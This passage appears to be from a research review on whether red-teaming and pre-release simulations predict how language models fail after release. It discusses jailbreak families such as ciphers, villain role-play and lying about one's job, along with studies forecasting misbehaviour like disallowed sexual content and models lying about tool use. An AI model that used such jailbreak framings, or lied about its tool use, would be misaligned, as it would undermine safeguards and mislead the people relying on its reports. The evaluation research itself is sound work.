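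They divided the English prompts by month, user type and place, which gave 192 combinations of training data and later use. In one case, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo had to answer prompts from California. They measured the shifts with MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 (completely different) to 1 (alike). The average was 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between places, so the prompts varied much more by place than over time.

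To measure the effect on performance, the researchers fine-tuned three small base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each set of training data. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's responses with those of a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test. The models without matching training data lost 73 percent of these comparisons on average, and 88 percent when the training prompts came from a different type of user.

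These figures show how often models lost comparisons, not how often they made errors. A model can lose with an acceptable answer if its rival's is slightly better, and two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The study also measured answer quality, not whether models refused harmful requests. Leading models train on much broader data, so natural shifts may affect them less.

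Even so, the results suggest that red-teaming with the four families misses natural shifts, which change the subjects people raise, the language they use and the kinds of help they want, all at once. A model could become good at refusing requests that use ciphers or villain role-play but still mishandle an unfamiliar way of asking for dangerous medical advice. Taori and colleagues found a weak link between the two kinds of robustness in image classifiers, which gives some reason for concern, but nobody appears to have run the equivalent comparison for refusal.

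### Do the results predict failures after release?

Resemblance to real use matters mainly because it might make a test's results a better guide to how a model behaves after release. Researchers could check this more directly by using the test results to predict, before release, how often the model will fail, and then comparing the prediction with the actual failure rate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

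For jailbreaks, a prediction requires more than an ASR. If each attack belongs to only one family, then:

successful attacks per million requests = sum over the families of (attempts per million requests × success rate)

Suppose that in every million requests, attackers send 2 encoded requests and 200 in which they lie about their jobs. If 40 percent of the encoded requests and 2 percent of the lies succeed, the encoded requests produce 0.8 successes per million and the lies produce 4, even though the encoded requests have a success rate 20 times as high. A red team can estimate the success rates, but the number of attempts can only come from data on real use. This calculation assumes that real attackers succeed as often as the red team does.

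Williams and colleagues have come closest to testing whether results before release predict behaviour in real use, although they studied ordinary misbehaviour rather than jailbreaks. They took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then graded the replies for problems such as disallowed sexual content or lying about using tools. After the new model's release, they graded its real conversations in the same way. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations.

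The simulation was compared with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. When the real rate of a problem had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The Challenging Prompts were right in 7 of 13, about as often as a coin toss. Red-teaming prompts chosen because they cause failures may therefore be a bad guide to how often failures will happen.

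The simulation was worse at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers also corrected errors in their inputs after seeing the results, so they do not treat the final comparison with the difficult prompts as confirming their hypothesis.

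Simulation can't replace red-teaming for finding rare, disastrous failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend using both. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar combination, in which red-teaming finds possible failures and field testing measures how often they occur in regular use.

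Outside researchers can't see private conversations, but public ones may be a partial substitute. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and five OpenAI models. The predicted and real rates were moderately correlated (0.65), and 95 percent of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for agent-related problems, which is unsurprising because WildChat is mostly short chats from 2023 and 2024.

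Sheahan and Carroll also found tentative evidence that artificial tests can rank models correctly. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour. For 11 models scored by both methods, Petri and the WildChat simulation put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Both methods may be measuring a general tendency towards safe behaviour. But the researchers caution that common faults, such as inventing facts, may drive both rankings, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. An OpenAI model produced the WildChat scores in this comparison and may favour its own company's models, although a different OpenAI judge gave almost the same order.

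No comparable study appears to exist for role-play, moral justification, incrementalisation or technical obfuscation. A developer could run one by recording each family's attack success rate on several models before release, then measuring how often attackers who used that family succeeded afterwards. The post-release figure would miss undetected attacks, and for the most dangerous subjects there might be too few attempts to estimate a success rate.

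Successful red-teaming would further complicate the comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that open-ended red-teaming changes the distribution of test prompts as it finds new attacks. Developers also use the results to repair the model, after which the original attack success rate should no longer predict anything. A new prediction would require testing the repaired model with attacks that were not used in the repair.
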